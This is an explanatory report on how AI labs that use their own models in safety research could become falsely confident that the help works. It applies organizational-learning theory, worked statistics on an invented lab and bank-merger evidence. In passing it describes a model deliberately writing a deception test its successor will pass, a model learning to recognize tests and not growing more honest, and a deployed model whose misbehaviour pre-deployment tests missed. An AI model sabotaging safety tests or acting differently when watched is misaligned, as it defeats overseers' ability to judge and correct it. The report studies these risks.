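# Superstitious learning in AI labs that rely on their own models for safety research

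## What is superstitious learning, and why might it happen in AI labs?

In organizational research, "superstitious learning" means becoming confident that an action works, or that it fails, because of outcomes the action did not cause. If a sales team rewrites its script in the same month that its main rival goes bankrupt, sales will rise, and the team may credit the script and keep it for years. This could also happen in AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they now use their own models in research meant to keep those models safe. A lab has to judge, largely from experience, whether this help makes the research better or worse. It may become sure of an answer even if its experience provides little evidence about the help's effect.

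### From pigeons to organizations

The word "superstitious" goes back to an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He kept pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, reported that six of eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner explained that a bird happens to be making some movement when the food arrives and tends to repeat it. The next feeding is then more likely to coincide with that movement, which strengthens the habit again. The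 habit could also persist long after the food stopped. One bird that had taken to hopping from side to side made more than 10,000 further hops after Skinner switched off the clock, before it more or less stopped.

Later researchers disputed Skinner's interpretation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) re-examined the design in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, and Timberlake and Lucas (1985) concluded that the birds' movements probably come from the species' typical feeding behavior, which frequent food triggers. The organizational concept borrowed Skinner's idea but does not depend on his being right about the birds.

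In 1975 the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen gave the idea a place in a model of how organizations learn. As Kim (1993) sets the model out, in a thesis on organizational learning, the process runs in a circle:

individual beliefs → individual action → organizational action → response of the environment → individual beliefs

Suppose a researcher at a lab believes that the lab's model writes good safety tests. She has it write some, and the lab adopts them and releases a new model that passes them. Months go by without a serious incident, and her belief grows stronger, which completes the circle.

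March and Olsen asked what happens when a link in the circle breaks. The researcher may learn something that her role does not let her act on. She may act, but the lab may not follow. Or she may be unable to tell what happened after the release, or why, and fall back on what Schulz (2001), in a review of the field, calls "myths, illusions, or ideology". In superstitious learning, the break is between the organization's action and the environment's response. The quiet months would have come with or without the tests the model wrote, perhaps because the new model was harmless to begin with or because few users put it in a situation where it would have misbehaved. Nothing else in the circle looks wrong, because people still act on what they believe, the lab still acts on what they find, and everyone still draws a lesson from the results.

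Later work builds on the definition in Barbara Levitt and James March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), which says that superstitious learning occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about how their actions connect to the outcomes. Levitt and March traced it mainly to situations in which an organization would judge the outcome the same way whatever it had done. In very good times, or when targets are low, almost any routine appears to succeed, so the organization commits itself to the routines it happened to try first. In very bad times, or when targets are high, no routine appears to succeed, so the organization keeps switching routines and can never settle on one. Targets that move quickly toward current performance also cause problems, because whether a result lands above or below them becomes almost a matter of chance.

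So a lab can overrate or underrate its AI assistance. A lab whose models rarely cause visible harm may credit AI assistance for a safety record it would have had anyway. A team stuck on a problem that nobody can solve yet may give up on AI assistance after failures that would have happened with any method. Levitt and March name two groups as prone to superstition, both common in AI labs: technicians getting to know a new technology, and executives who have learned from their promotions to overrate their control over risk.

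A belief learned superstitiously can still be true, because the definition concerns how the belief was formed. A lab's models may improve its safety research even if the lab's reasons for thinking so are worthless. But if conditions change and the belief becomes false, the lab will have no way to notice.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Levitt and March were mostly concerned with causal ambiguity, in which an organization knows the outcome but not which of its actions produced it. Suppose a lab's new model lies less often in tests than its older model did. The lab changed the training data, used more computing power and hired a new team, and the older model wrote half of the training code. Any of these could have caused the improvement.

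In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) added outcome ambiguity, which is not knowing whether an outcome was good or bad. In the same example, the new model may lie less because it is more honest, or because it has become better at recognizing a test. The lab then doesn't know whether the result is good, and working out which change produced it will not help.

Zollo's account of what people do in this position is the part that matters most for labs. When managers cannot tell how well past projects went, they use the number of projects as a stand-in for their skill. Experience raises two things, competence (an understanding of which actions lead to which results) and confidence in that competence, and the two need not rise together. Zollo calls the result a "confidence trap" when an extra unit of experience adds more to confidence than to competence:

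dConfidence/dExperience > dCompetence/dExperience

More experience then makes matters worse. In *Superstitious learning in strategic events*, Zollo (2009) reported this pattern among US bank mergers. A lab that had run a thousand AI-assisted safety studies without knowing how many reached a correct conclusion would be in a similar position. Its researchers would be very practiced at running such studies, and that practice would feel to them like knowing whether the studies work.

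### Errors that look similar

Several better-known errors can leave a lab with the same unfounded confidence, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an engineer might approve a code change because the model that reviewed it found no problems. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's automated code review, Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as one of its risks. Automation bias is a lack of attention to a particular piece of work, and closer reading would fix it. In superstitious learning, people draw the wrong general lesson from many pieces of work, which can happen even when they read every line. The two reinforce each other, since someone who has learned to trust the reviewer for bad reasons will check less.

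With motivated reasoning, people reach a conclusion because they want it. For example, a manager whose budget depends on a project with AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reads a mixed result as a success. Levitt and March describe a common form, in which advocates of a policy take its failure as a sign that the organization did not pursue it hard enough. Having someone with no stake in the answer judge the results would help with motivated reasoning, but much less with superstitious learning, because an impartial judge would still have only the same uninformative record.

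The concept closest to superstitious learning is normalization of deviance, in which people drift away from a safety rule, one harmless exception at a time, until the exception becomes the practice. For example, a lab might require a human to sign off on every safety test, skip the signature once to meet a deadline, see no ill effect, and stop asking for it within six months. Superstitious learning often contributes to this drift, because people take the fact that nothing went wrong as proof that the signature was unnecessary. But a lab can also learn superstitiously while following all its rules.

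Superstitious learning differs from deliberate sabotage, in which a model intends to mislead researchers. For example, a model that has acquired aims of its own might, when a researcher asks it for a test of deception, write one that its successor will pass. Superstitious learning can happen without any such intent, so a lab that had ruled out sabotage would still be exposed to it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could persuade researchers that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

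### What labs hand to their models

This report concerns two kinds of work, alignment and security. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend, and to find out whether it does. They devise training methods, build situations that tempt a model to lie or overstep its instructions, and study the model's internal computations. They combine many such results into a safety assessment, an overall judgment of how likely the model is to be safe. Security work protects the lab's systems, including the files that contain the trained models, from intruders and from the lab's own AI agents if they misbehave. Much of this work is finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, is part of both alignment and security work.

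AI assistance means any use of a lab's own models in this work, from writing a few lines of code to running a whole study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of how much it uses such assistance. According to its *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. The 80 percent figure covers the whole company, not alignment or security code separately, but it does mean that safety researchers at Anthropic work on software written mostly by Claude. The company also reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code that a typical engineer merges per day.

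Labs are also automating code review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before engineers can merge them. When the company ran this reviewer over its past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. OpenAI had a similar reason to automate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain, in an article also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that agents produce code faster than people can inspect it. A model now reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval), and Trębacz reports that 80 percent of the reactions to its comments were positive. That figure reflects whether engineers like the reviews, but it doesn't measure how many serious bugs the reviews miss. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that has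 automated review further. Its agents review each other's changes and revise them until every agent reviewer approves, and people may look at the result but do not have to.

Models also run experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, working for a total of 800 hours at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In another study, Anthropic had agents look for methods that reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar division of labor, in which coding agents write code and run experiments,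 often several at once, while humans set the priorities and assess the results.

Labs also delegate some of the safety assessment itself to models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card's broadest alignment test is an automated audit, which the outside summary *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes. People write about 1,150 scenario descriptions, and an investigator model uses them to conduct 2,300 sessions with the model under test. The investigator plays the users, invents the results of tool calls, and rewinds the conversation to try another line of attack. A separate judge model then scores the behavior on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described an earlier release as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude".

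People are still involved in this research. Anthropic reports that Claude falls well short of skilled humans in choosing which goals to pursue. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its three new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). People therefore still decide how much to delegate, and they base that decision on what they think they have learned so far.

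### Why the conditions fit

Safety work gives AI labs poor evidence to learn from. The most serious failures are rare, and Levitt and March single out improbable events with grave consequences as especially hard to learn from. There are few cases to compare, and when one does occur, disputes over responsibility and liability make it harder to investigate. Meanwhile, a lab mostly sees no serious failures, which is what it would see after good safety work and, most of the time, after mediocre safety work too.

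Failures also surface late. In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, after pausing its use over safety and alignment failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring of the model's internal use had revealed behavior that pre-deployment tests missed. This counts in favor of OpenAI's monitoring. But until then, anyone who had taken the earlier test results as evidence that the testing worked was drawing a false lesson, and that lesson would take longer to correct if a failure appeared only in wide public use.

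A lab also cannot speed things up by causing the failure on purpose, as an engineer does by loading a test beam until it breaks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that a lab cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore have to study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as a score on a simulated temptation, for a property they cannot measure directly. A comment on the forum post *Anti-slop interventions* contrasts this with ordinary AI development, where trial and error is available. If a method for making models more capable does not work, the next training run will show it. This suggests that a lab could be well calibrated about AI assistance in building models but badly calibrated about the same assistance in making them safe, and could carry its confidence over from the first to the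 second without noticing.

Labs also replace their models faster than anyone can evaluate them. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 in between. If a lab takes a year to learn how well its model did at safety research, it will no longer be using that model. Levitt and March warn that organizations tend to drift randomly rather than improve when they change their routines often and alter a situation before they understand it.

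Skinner's birds formed habits readily when food came every 15 seconds and much less readily when it came once a minute. A lab waits years for a verdict on its safety work, which is probably too rare a reward to form habits, but it gets other rewards often. Code runs, a benchmark score rises, or an agent finishes a report by the afternoon. These events are pleasant, but they mostly show that somebody completed a task. Even Anthropic's measure of Claude's success in coding sessions has this limitation. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but this can include sessions with errors that both the user and the judge missed.

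There are reasons to expect less trouble than this implies. Some of the work gives fast, reliable feedback. Programmers can see whether a program crashes, and someone who finds a security flaw can usually demonstrate it. Labs also know that their own impressions can be wrong. When Anthropic polled its research staff on how much more they produced with Claude, it published the answer with a warning that the true figure was probably lower. Superstitious learning is therefore likely to vary within a lab, and to be worst in research whose results nobody can check against real-world outcomes.

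No study published by late 2026 appears to apply the concept of superstitious learning directly to AI labs. The case that it happens there is inferred from a theory developed for other organizations and from indirect evidence about how labs work. The closest work is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which predicts systematic, undetected errors in alignment research wherever the work is hard to supervise, whether people or agents do it. Such errors are a separate problem from a lab misjudging what its models contribute to the research, and either can occur without the other. A lab might produce flawed studies and rightly distrust them, or produce sound studies and credit its models with work that its people did.

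## How do noise and delay lead a lab to a confident false belief?

Larkfield is an invented AI lab, and its numbers are invented too. It completes 100 alignment and security projects a year, such as building a test for deception or checking the code that guards its model files. It has begun to use its own model in these projects and wants to know whether this improves them. In fact, the AI assistance makes them worse by doubling the rate of grave flaws, meaning mistakes that could let a dangerous model or an intruder through. Although everyone at Larkfield is careful and honest, the lab can still become sure that the assistance helps.

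### Confidence that grows on its own

In trial-and-error learning, as Levitt and March describe it, an organization becomes more likely to repeat a routine that it associates with success. A one-line formula captures the idea. Let p be Larkfield's confidence, between 0 and 1, that AI assistance improves its safety work. After each assisted project that looks successful,

new p = p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

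Each apparent success therefore moves Larkfield's confidence a tenth of the remaining way to 1. If Larkfield starts undecided, at 0.5, its confidence after n apparent successes is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.55 after one, 0.83 after ten and 0.94 after twenty. At 100 projects a year, twenty projects take about ten weeks.

The formula has no term for how the same projects would have gone without AI assistance. A lab with a harmful assistant would therefore follow the same curve as a lab with an excellent one, as long as their projects looked equally successful.

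Visible failures do not correct this. If each failure cuts p by a tenth of its value, a single failure takes Larkfield from 0.94 to 0.85, and nine more apparent successes bring it back. If a share q of projects looks successful, the average change per project is 0.1 × (q − p), so over time p settles around q. If 95 percent of Larkfield's projects looked successful before it used AI, and 95 percent still do, the lab will end up about 95 percent confident in a tool that made no visible difference.

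People learn less mechanically than this. Larkfield's leaders would want better evidence than a feeling that things are going well, and would probably look at how often the lab's safety work has failed.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the lab misses a serious flaw in 1 percent of projects done without AI and 2 percent of projects done with it. Only one in five of these flaws is discovered within a year, perhaps when a user encounters the bad behavior or an outside researcher reports a hole in the code. By then, the lab has therefore seen a serious flaw in 0.2 percent of unassisted projects and 0.4 percent of assisted ones.

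After a year, the chance that 100 projects all look clean is about 67 percent (0.996¹⁰⁰) if they are assisted and about 82 percent (0.998¹⁰⁰) if they are unassisted. So the lab will most likely see no problems in the assisted projects, even though the tool is harmful.

Larkfield's head of research knows these rates and initially thinks it equally likely that the assistance is harmless, leaving the flaw rate at 1 percent, or harmful, raising it to 2 percent. A clean year is 82/67, or about 1.2, times as likely if the assistance is harmless as if it is harmful, so after one she should put the odds at about 55–45 in favor of harmless. If one flaw had surfaced during the year, she should have put them at about 62–38 in favor of harmful. Neither result justifies a firm opinion, but a year with no failures would feel very different to the lab's staff from a year with one.

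She would need about 1,470 clean projects in a row, nearly 15 years of work, to become 95 percent sure that the assistance was harmless. Even if it were harmless, the chance of such a streak would be only about 5 percent.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the work is sound. After a clean year of assisted projects at the 2 percent rate, the chance that at least one contains a hidden grave flaw is still about 80 percent.

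These figures are based on the assumption that projects fail independently, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Projects that rely on the same model may share its blind spots and so have correlated errors. Suppose one model in ten has a serious blind spot that raises the flaw rate to 11 percent in every project that uses it, while the other nine models leave the rate at 1 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but a lab that uses one model for a year has about a 75 percent chance of a clean record, up from 67 percent. A clean year would move the head of research's odds only to about 52–48.

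Engineers who certify safety-critical software know this problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what one can conclude when a system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, passes all its tests. They found that assuming the tests are independent can make the conclusion extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. They propose building doubt about independence into the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound on the failure rate.

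### How many projects a comparison takes

Larkfield could compare assisted projects with unassisted ones instead of judging the assisted record alone. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, which the medical guide *Statistical primer* sets out, gives the number of projects needed in each group:

n = [1.960 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two flaw rates and m is their average. The constant 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the groups do not differ, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

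With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, the top of the fraction is (0.337 + 0.145)², or about 0.232, and the bottom is 0.0001. Larkfield therefore needs about 2,300 projects in each group if it eventually finds every flaw. If only a fifth of flaws surface, the rates it can compare are 0.002 and 0.004. The top of the fraction shrinks about fivefold, but the bottom shrinks 25-fold because it is the square of the difference, so Larkfield needs about 11,700 projects in each group.

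| Visible flaw rate without AI | Visible flaw rate with AI | Projects needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 0.2% | 2% | about 530 |

If Larkfield's assistant multiplied grave flaws by ten, the lab could find out with about 100 projects per group, or about 530 if most flaws stayed hidden (last two rows). Frequent failures are also easy to compare (first row). Moderate harm is hard to detect when failures are rarely visible. A lab that ran 100 projects per group every year would need 23 years to detect a doubling of grave flaws if it found every flaw, and 117 years if it found a fifth of them.

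The lab would also need to keep doing some projects without AI help. At a lab such as Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, it might be hard to find a project done without it.

Labs could pool their records to gather enough evidence sooner. Levitt and March recommend learning from other organizations when one's own experience is scarce, but they warn that organizations overestimate how much evidence they gain this way. If the experiences are not independent, part of what each organization learns from the others repeats what it already believed. Ten labs that used similar models and tests, and read one another's papers, would have much less than ten labs' worth of evidence.

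### Verdicts on models the lab no longer uses

Now suppose that Larkfield needs twelve months to learn how a project turned out, and that it replaces its model every three months. It uses model A from January to March, then B, C and D for the rest of the year. It learns how A's first project turned out the following January, when it is starting to use E. Its newest evidence about outcomes is therefore about a model four releases old. It won't learn how E's first project turned out until it is starting to use I.

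To apply the verdict on A to E, Larkfield has to assume that the two models are similar. E may be more reliable, in which case A's failures make the lab too pessimistic. E may also have improved more at writing convincing reports than at reaching correct conclusions, and then A's successes make the lab too optimistic. At 100 projects a year, the lab also has only 25 projects from each model, while the comparison above needed thousands.

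Larkfield could keep one model for longer and get a better estimate of it, but it would then learn less about the alternatives, as Levitt and March note. Its competitors would also have stopped using that model by then.

The lab sees at once whether a report looks good, so it can become confident before its verdicts arrive. By the earlier formula, Larkfield's confidence reaches 0.94 before it retires model A, and more than nine months before it learns whether any of A's projects contained a grave flaw that took a year to surface.

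Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman's *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* opens with an example of this mixture of fast and slow feedback in factories. Managers who had to raise output pressed people to work harder. Output rose immediately, partly because workers skipped maintenance and process improvement, and the resulting breakdowns came later. The managers concluded that pressure worked, that their workers were lazy, and that trying to improve the process was a waste of time, even when all of this was false.

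To test whether delay alone could cause such mistakes, Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a manager who divides workers' time between production, maintenance and improvement, which take progressively longer to produce results. The task was otherwise easy. One division of time was best, it never changed, and performance improved smoothly as the manager got closer to it. They tried four ways of learning. The simplest repeated whatever had been followed by good results, much like Larkfield's formula. The most sophisticated used statistical regression to estimate how much each activity contributed, and was given the correct form of the equation. All four found the best division when results were immediate. With delays, the manager could settle on a poor division and believe it was the best, with any of the four methods. So Larkfield could not count on better data analysis to prevent this mistake,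 particularly if it misjudged how long its failures took to appear.

Delay also increases the number of possible histories a lab has to compare. Suppose Larkfield decides every quarter whether to use AI assistance, and its safety record depends on its last four decisions. That gives 2⁴, or 16, possible histories. If the record depends on the last eight decisions, there are 256. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, found in computer simulations that the difficulty grows exponentially in this way. The simulated organizations also undervalued the early steps of strategies that took time to produce benefits, and often gave up on those strategies too soon. At Larkfield, building a good way to check AI-written work could be such a strategy, since it takes researchers' time now and its benefit is visible only when it catches a problem.

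In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020), members of the public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups toward options that produced quick results. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they initially believed in. The managers trusted their initial beliefs more, and did worse than the other participants when those beliefs did not fit the task. If this carries over to AI labs, a senior researcher's experience with earlier models could be a disadvantage once the models have changed in important ways.

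The two studies found different effects across organizations. In Rahmandad's simulations, delay made organizations more different from one another because early chance events led them in different directions. Rahmandad and Gary found that delay and uncertainty can make people converge, especially when they start with similar beliefs. People at leading AI labs have often trained in the same field and read the same research, so convergence seems more likely there. In that case, agreement among labs that AI assistance helps would be weak evidence that it does.

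Delayed feedback may also lead a lab to blame the wrong tool. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) asked people to command a fleet in a naval video game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what came next. After bad games, players often could not identify which of their decisions had caused the trouble. They tended to blame one of the advisers and then revise decisions that had little to do with the loss. The study analyzed only 26 players, and a research lab, unlike a player, has records and months to study them. But a lab must also sort through many more decisions without being told which ones mattered.

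### When everything changes at once

Larkfield grows while it waits for its verdicts. Say it finishes 40 safety studies in the year before it adopts AI assistance and 120 in the year after. Its staff has doubled, and extra computing power lets each person finish 1.2 times as many studies. Together these account for a factor of 2.4, so AI assistance accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25. But anyone who compares the two years sees that output tripled, and the new AI tool is the most noticeable change.

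Larkfield also could not recover the right figure from its totals. If the extra computing power contributed a factor of 1.5, AI assistance had no effect on speed, since 2 × 1.5 = 3. If it contributed 1.875, AI assistance slowed people down by a fifth. All three explanations fit the two annual totals perfectly, and more years of data would not help much if staff, computing power and AI use kept rising together.

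Growth can hide damage to quality in the same way. Suppose Larkfield hires better reviewers, who on their own would cut the rate of grave flaws from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, but AI assistance doubles that to 0.8 percent. Even if every flaw were found immediately, the lab would see a lower rate of flaws than before it adopted AI. It could easily conclude that AI assistance had made its work safer, when AI assistance had undone most of the benefit of hiring better reviewers.

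A lab can also change its definition of success. Levitt and March describe organizations that switch to a different indicator, and they cite evidence that decision-makers reinterpret their goals or the outcomes until they can consider themselves successful. Larkfield might have adopted its assistant to reduce the number of grave flaws. A year later, it has hardly any data on flaws but knows that its number of studies has tripled, so it reports that number in its annual review instead.

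In the earlier formula, confidence settles around the share of projects that look successful, so such reinterpretation raises it. If half of Larkfield's assisted projects met their original goals, its confidence would hover around 0.5. If people also counted half of the disappointing projects as successes ("we learned a lot about the tool"), its confidence would rise to about 0.75, even though the work was the same.

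### Giving up too early

Larkfield could also make the opposite mistake and reject a tool that works. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one way this happens the "hot stove effect". Someone who avoids an option after a bad experience never learns whether that experience was typical, while someone who has a misleadingly good experience tries the option again and finds out. People therefore tend to correct their overestimates more often than their underestimates.

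Suppose a Larkfield team tries model A on three projects, two of which go badly, and then bans AI assistance. If model E would have done the same work well, the team won't find out, because the ban stops it from gathering evidence. It will correctly remember that it tested AI assistance and that the test failed. Relying on that result is a more serious mistake when tools improve fast, since a verdict that was fair in January may be badly out of date by December.

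Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect occurs even when a bad first impression only reduces further trials instead of ending them. In his example, an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen.

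Say the first two trials average +1, for a total of 2. The ten further trials should average about zero, so her final estimate will be around 2/12, or +0.17. If the first two trials average −1, she adds just one more, and her final estimate will be around −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts shift the final estimate much further. Across all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end up below the true value. If payoffs are five times as variable, the average error is five times as large, so the problem is worse in noisy work.

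Denrell also shows that the bias reverses if a good start leads to fewer further measurements. For example, Larkfield might test a new assistant twice, then approve it after one more check if the results are good, or run ten more checks if they are bad. With the numbers swapped in this way, the average error becomes +0.141, and the lab overrates its assistants. This pattern seems likely in a lab that is keen to adopt AI, because it can use an approved tool constantly without measuring its effect. A skeptical team that stops using the tool can therefore end up underrating it, while an enthusiastic team that stops measuring it can end up overrating it, even if both teams started from the same point.

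According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise learning makes an organization less likely to reject a good option too soon, but more likely to persist with a bad one. A rule that every team must retry AI assistance with each new model would cure Larkfield's hot stove problem, but if the assistance were harmful, it would prolong the harm.

### Would a careful lab be fooled?

One objection is that a lab would recognize how little it knew if it reasoned like Larkfield's head of research. After the clean year, she used Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses, and she moved only to 55–45. The objection also has support from a classic result by the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some chance from the start will eventually learn it, provided the evidence is informative.

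The objection is right about a lab that knows how its evidence arises. Rare failures and long delays make such a lab uncertain rather than falsely confident. (Even Denrell's hot stove bias disappears on average for Bayesian learners, although most still underestimate the option and a few overestimate it by a larger amount.) But the head of research knew that one flaw in five surfaces within a year, which a real lab would not know.

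Suppose she had applied Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumed that every flaw surfaces. Three clean years, or 300 assisted projects, would then make her about 95 percent sure that the assistance was harmless. With the true detection rate, she should be only about 65 percent sure. Her mistake would not require extraordinary luck, because the harmful assistant has a 30 percent chance of producing this record.

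Treating the detection rate as unknown may not solve the problem. Suppose she thinks it could be one in five or one in ten, and Larkfield collects assisted projects for long enough to learn that grave flaws surface in exactly 0.2% of them. Harmless assistance with a detection rate of one in five would produce that figure (1% × 1/5 = 0.2%), but so would harmful assistance with a detection rate of one in ten (2% × 1/10 = 0.2%). Recording more surfaced flaws cannot distinguish between the two.

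Her final belief therefore depends on what she assumed about detection at the start. If she thought one in five was three times as likely as one in ten, she will end up 75 percent sure that the assistance is harmless. A colleague who saw the same data but started with the reverse assumption will end up 75 percent sure that it is harmful, and neither will have made an error in reasoning.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even very slight uncertainty about how evidence relates to the truth can leave two Bayesians in substantial disagreement after unlimited data. Whether it does depends on how much probability they give to extreme possibilities. The paper also illustrates why a reasonable person should doubt the source of evidence that is too uniform. Traces of nuclear material at three sites in a country suggest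 a secret weapons program, but traces in every building suggest a faulty detector. By the same logic, a lab that finds no grave flaws in thousands of projects should start to doubt its ability to find them.

The problem is familiar in testing self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when a system has had few or no failures, Bayesian conclusions about its safety depend heavily on the initial assumptions, and that convenient assumptions can be dangerous. Larkfield has a clean record, so the same warning applies to conclusions about its safety.

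Comparing assisted projects with unassisted ones would help only if the same share of flaws surfaced in both groups. AI assistance might lower that share, since researchers may find a polished AI-written report harder to fault, or may ask the same model to check its own work. If assistance doubles the number of flaws and halves the share that surface, both groups will show the same 0.2 percent rate of surfaced flaws. Even with 11,700 projects per group, Larkfield would then get a precise but misleading result that shows no harm from assistance.

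The lab's own confidence can also lower the detection rate. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who sets up a task for an AI, then decides how long to spend reviewing and correcting its output. They assume that workers often misjudge the AI, and write that beliefs about its capability "can often be superstitious" because feedback is noisy and new models arrive every few months. In their model, a worker who overrates the AI spends too little time reviewing. Over some range, a more capable AI can then make the pair less productive.

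Some illustrative numbers show why she might not notice. Suppose setting up a task takes one hour, and an hour of review gives a 63 percent chance of fixing a wrong answer. The AI alone is right 26 percent of the time. If the worker knew this, she would do best to review each task for about 41 minutes, and 63 percent of her tasks would be correct. If she believes the AI is right 45 percent of the time, she will review each task for about 11 minutes, and only 38 percent will be correct. She finishes 43 percent more tasks but 13 percent fewer correct ones. Unless someone checks the answers, only the increase in finished tasks is visible.

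Larkfield's reviewers could also create a blind spot by choosing what to check. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan) models a person who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only when the person decides to act. A doctor, for example, learns whether a suspicious growth is cancer if she orders a biopsy, but may never find out if she doesn't. Such a supervisor may never decide whether the machine is better, or may wrongly conclude that it is. A Larkfield researcher who investigates only the flaws the AI reports will learn about its false alarms but little about the flaws it misses, which are the errors that matter most in safety work.

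A lab therefore needs a separate estimate of how many flaws it misses. It could get one from, for example, a planted-flaw trial, in which someone inserts known errors and counts how many the reviewers find. Without such an estimate, the lab may be unable to tell whether its AI assistance helps, even after years of using it.

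## Where has superstitious learning been found in other organizations?

The most direct evidence comes from banks that bought other banks. New rules let US banks expand across state lines in the 1980s and 1990s, and many grew through a series of mergers. In *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009), Maurizio Zollo, who coined the term "confidence trap", reported that managers who thought their earlier mergers had gone well did worse at the next one than other managers, and that the gap grew with experience. His 2005 working paper gives the details.

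### Bank mergers

Zollo interviewed 45 decision-makers at 12 banks to work out what to ask, then surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies in 1996. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and were still independent, 51 replied. He dropped four with incomplete answers and 18 with fewer than five mergers, leaving 29 banks and 167 mergers from 1986 to 1995.

One manager at each bank, usually the person in charge of acquisitions or integrating acquired banks, rated every past merger on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". For each merger, Zollo measured perceived success as the share of the bank's earlier mergers that had received one of the top two ratings. This share averaged 48 percent.

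He measured actual performance by taking the buyer's monthly stock return for three years after the merger, subtracting the return on companies of similar size and valuation, and adding up the differences. On average, buyers trailed those companies by 13 percentage points. Managers' ratings of their mergers were almost uncorrelated with this measure (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Zollo then fitted a regression equation, which in simplified form is

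performance = a + b₁S + b₂(S × E) + b₃(S × W) + b₄(S × V) + other factors

Here S is perceived success in earlier mergers and E is the number of earlier mergers. W is the number of written tools the bank had for managing mergers, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models. V is the variety of its experience, measured by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability. The other factors include E, W and V on their own, the sizes of the two banks, and whether they operated in the same area. Zollo measured S, E, W and V in standard deviations from the average, so an average bank scores 0 on each.

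In a version without the three product terms, perceived success one standard deviation higher was associated with a three-year return 21 percentage points lower. That is roughly the difference between managers who considered 48 percent of their earlier mergers successful and those who considered 86 percent successful. In the full version, the estimates of b₁ to b₄ were −0.14, −0.18, +0.19 and +0.14. These estimates imply the following.

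| Type of bank | Difference in three-year return for one standard deviation more perceived success |
|---|---|
| Average on everything | −14 points |
| About ten more earlier mergers than average | −32 points |
| About four more written tools than average | +5 points |
| More varied experience (one standard deviation) | 0 points |
| About ten more mergers and four more tools | −13 points |

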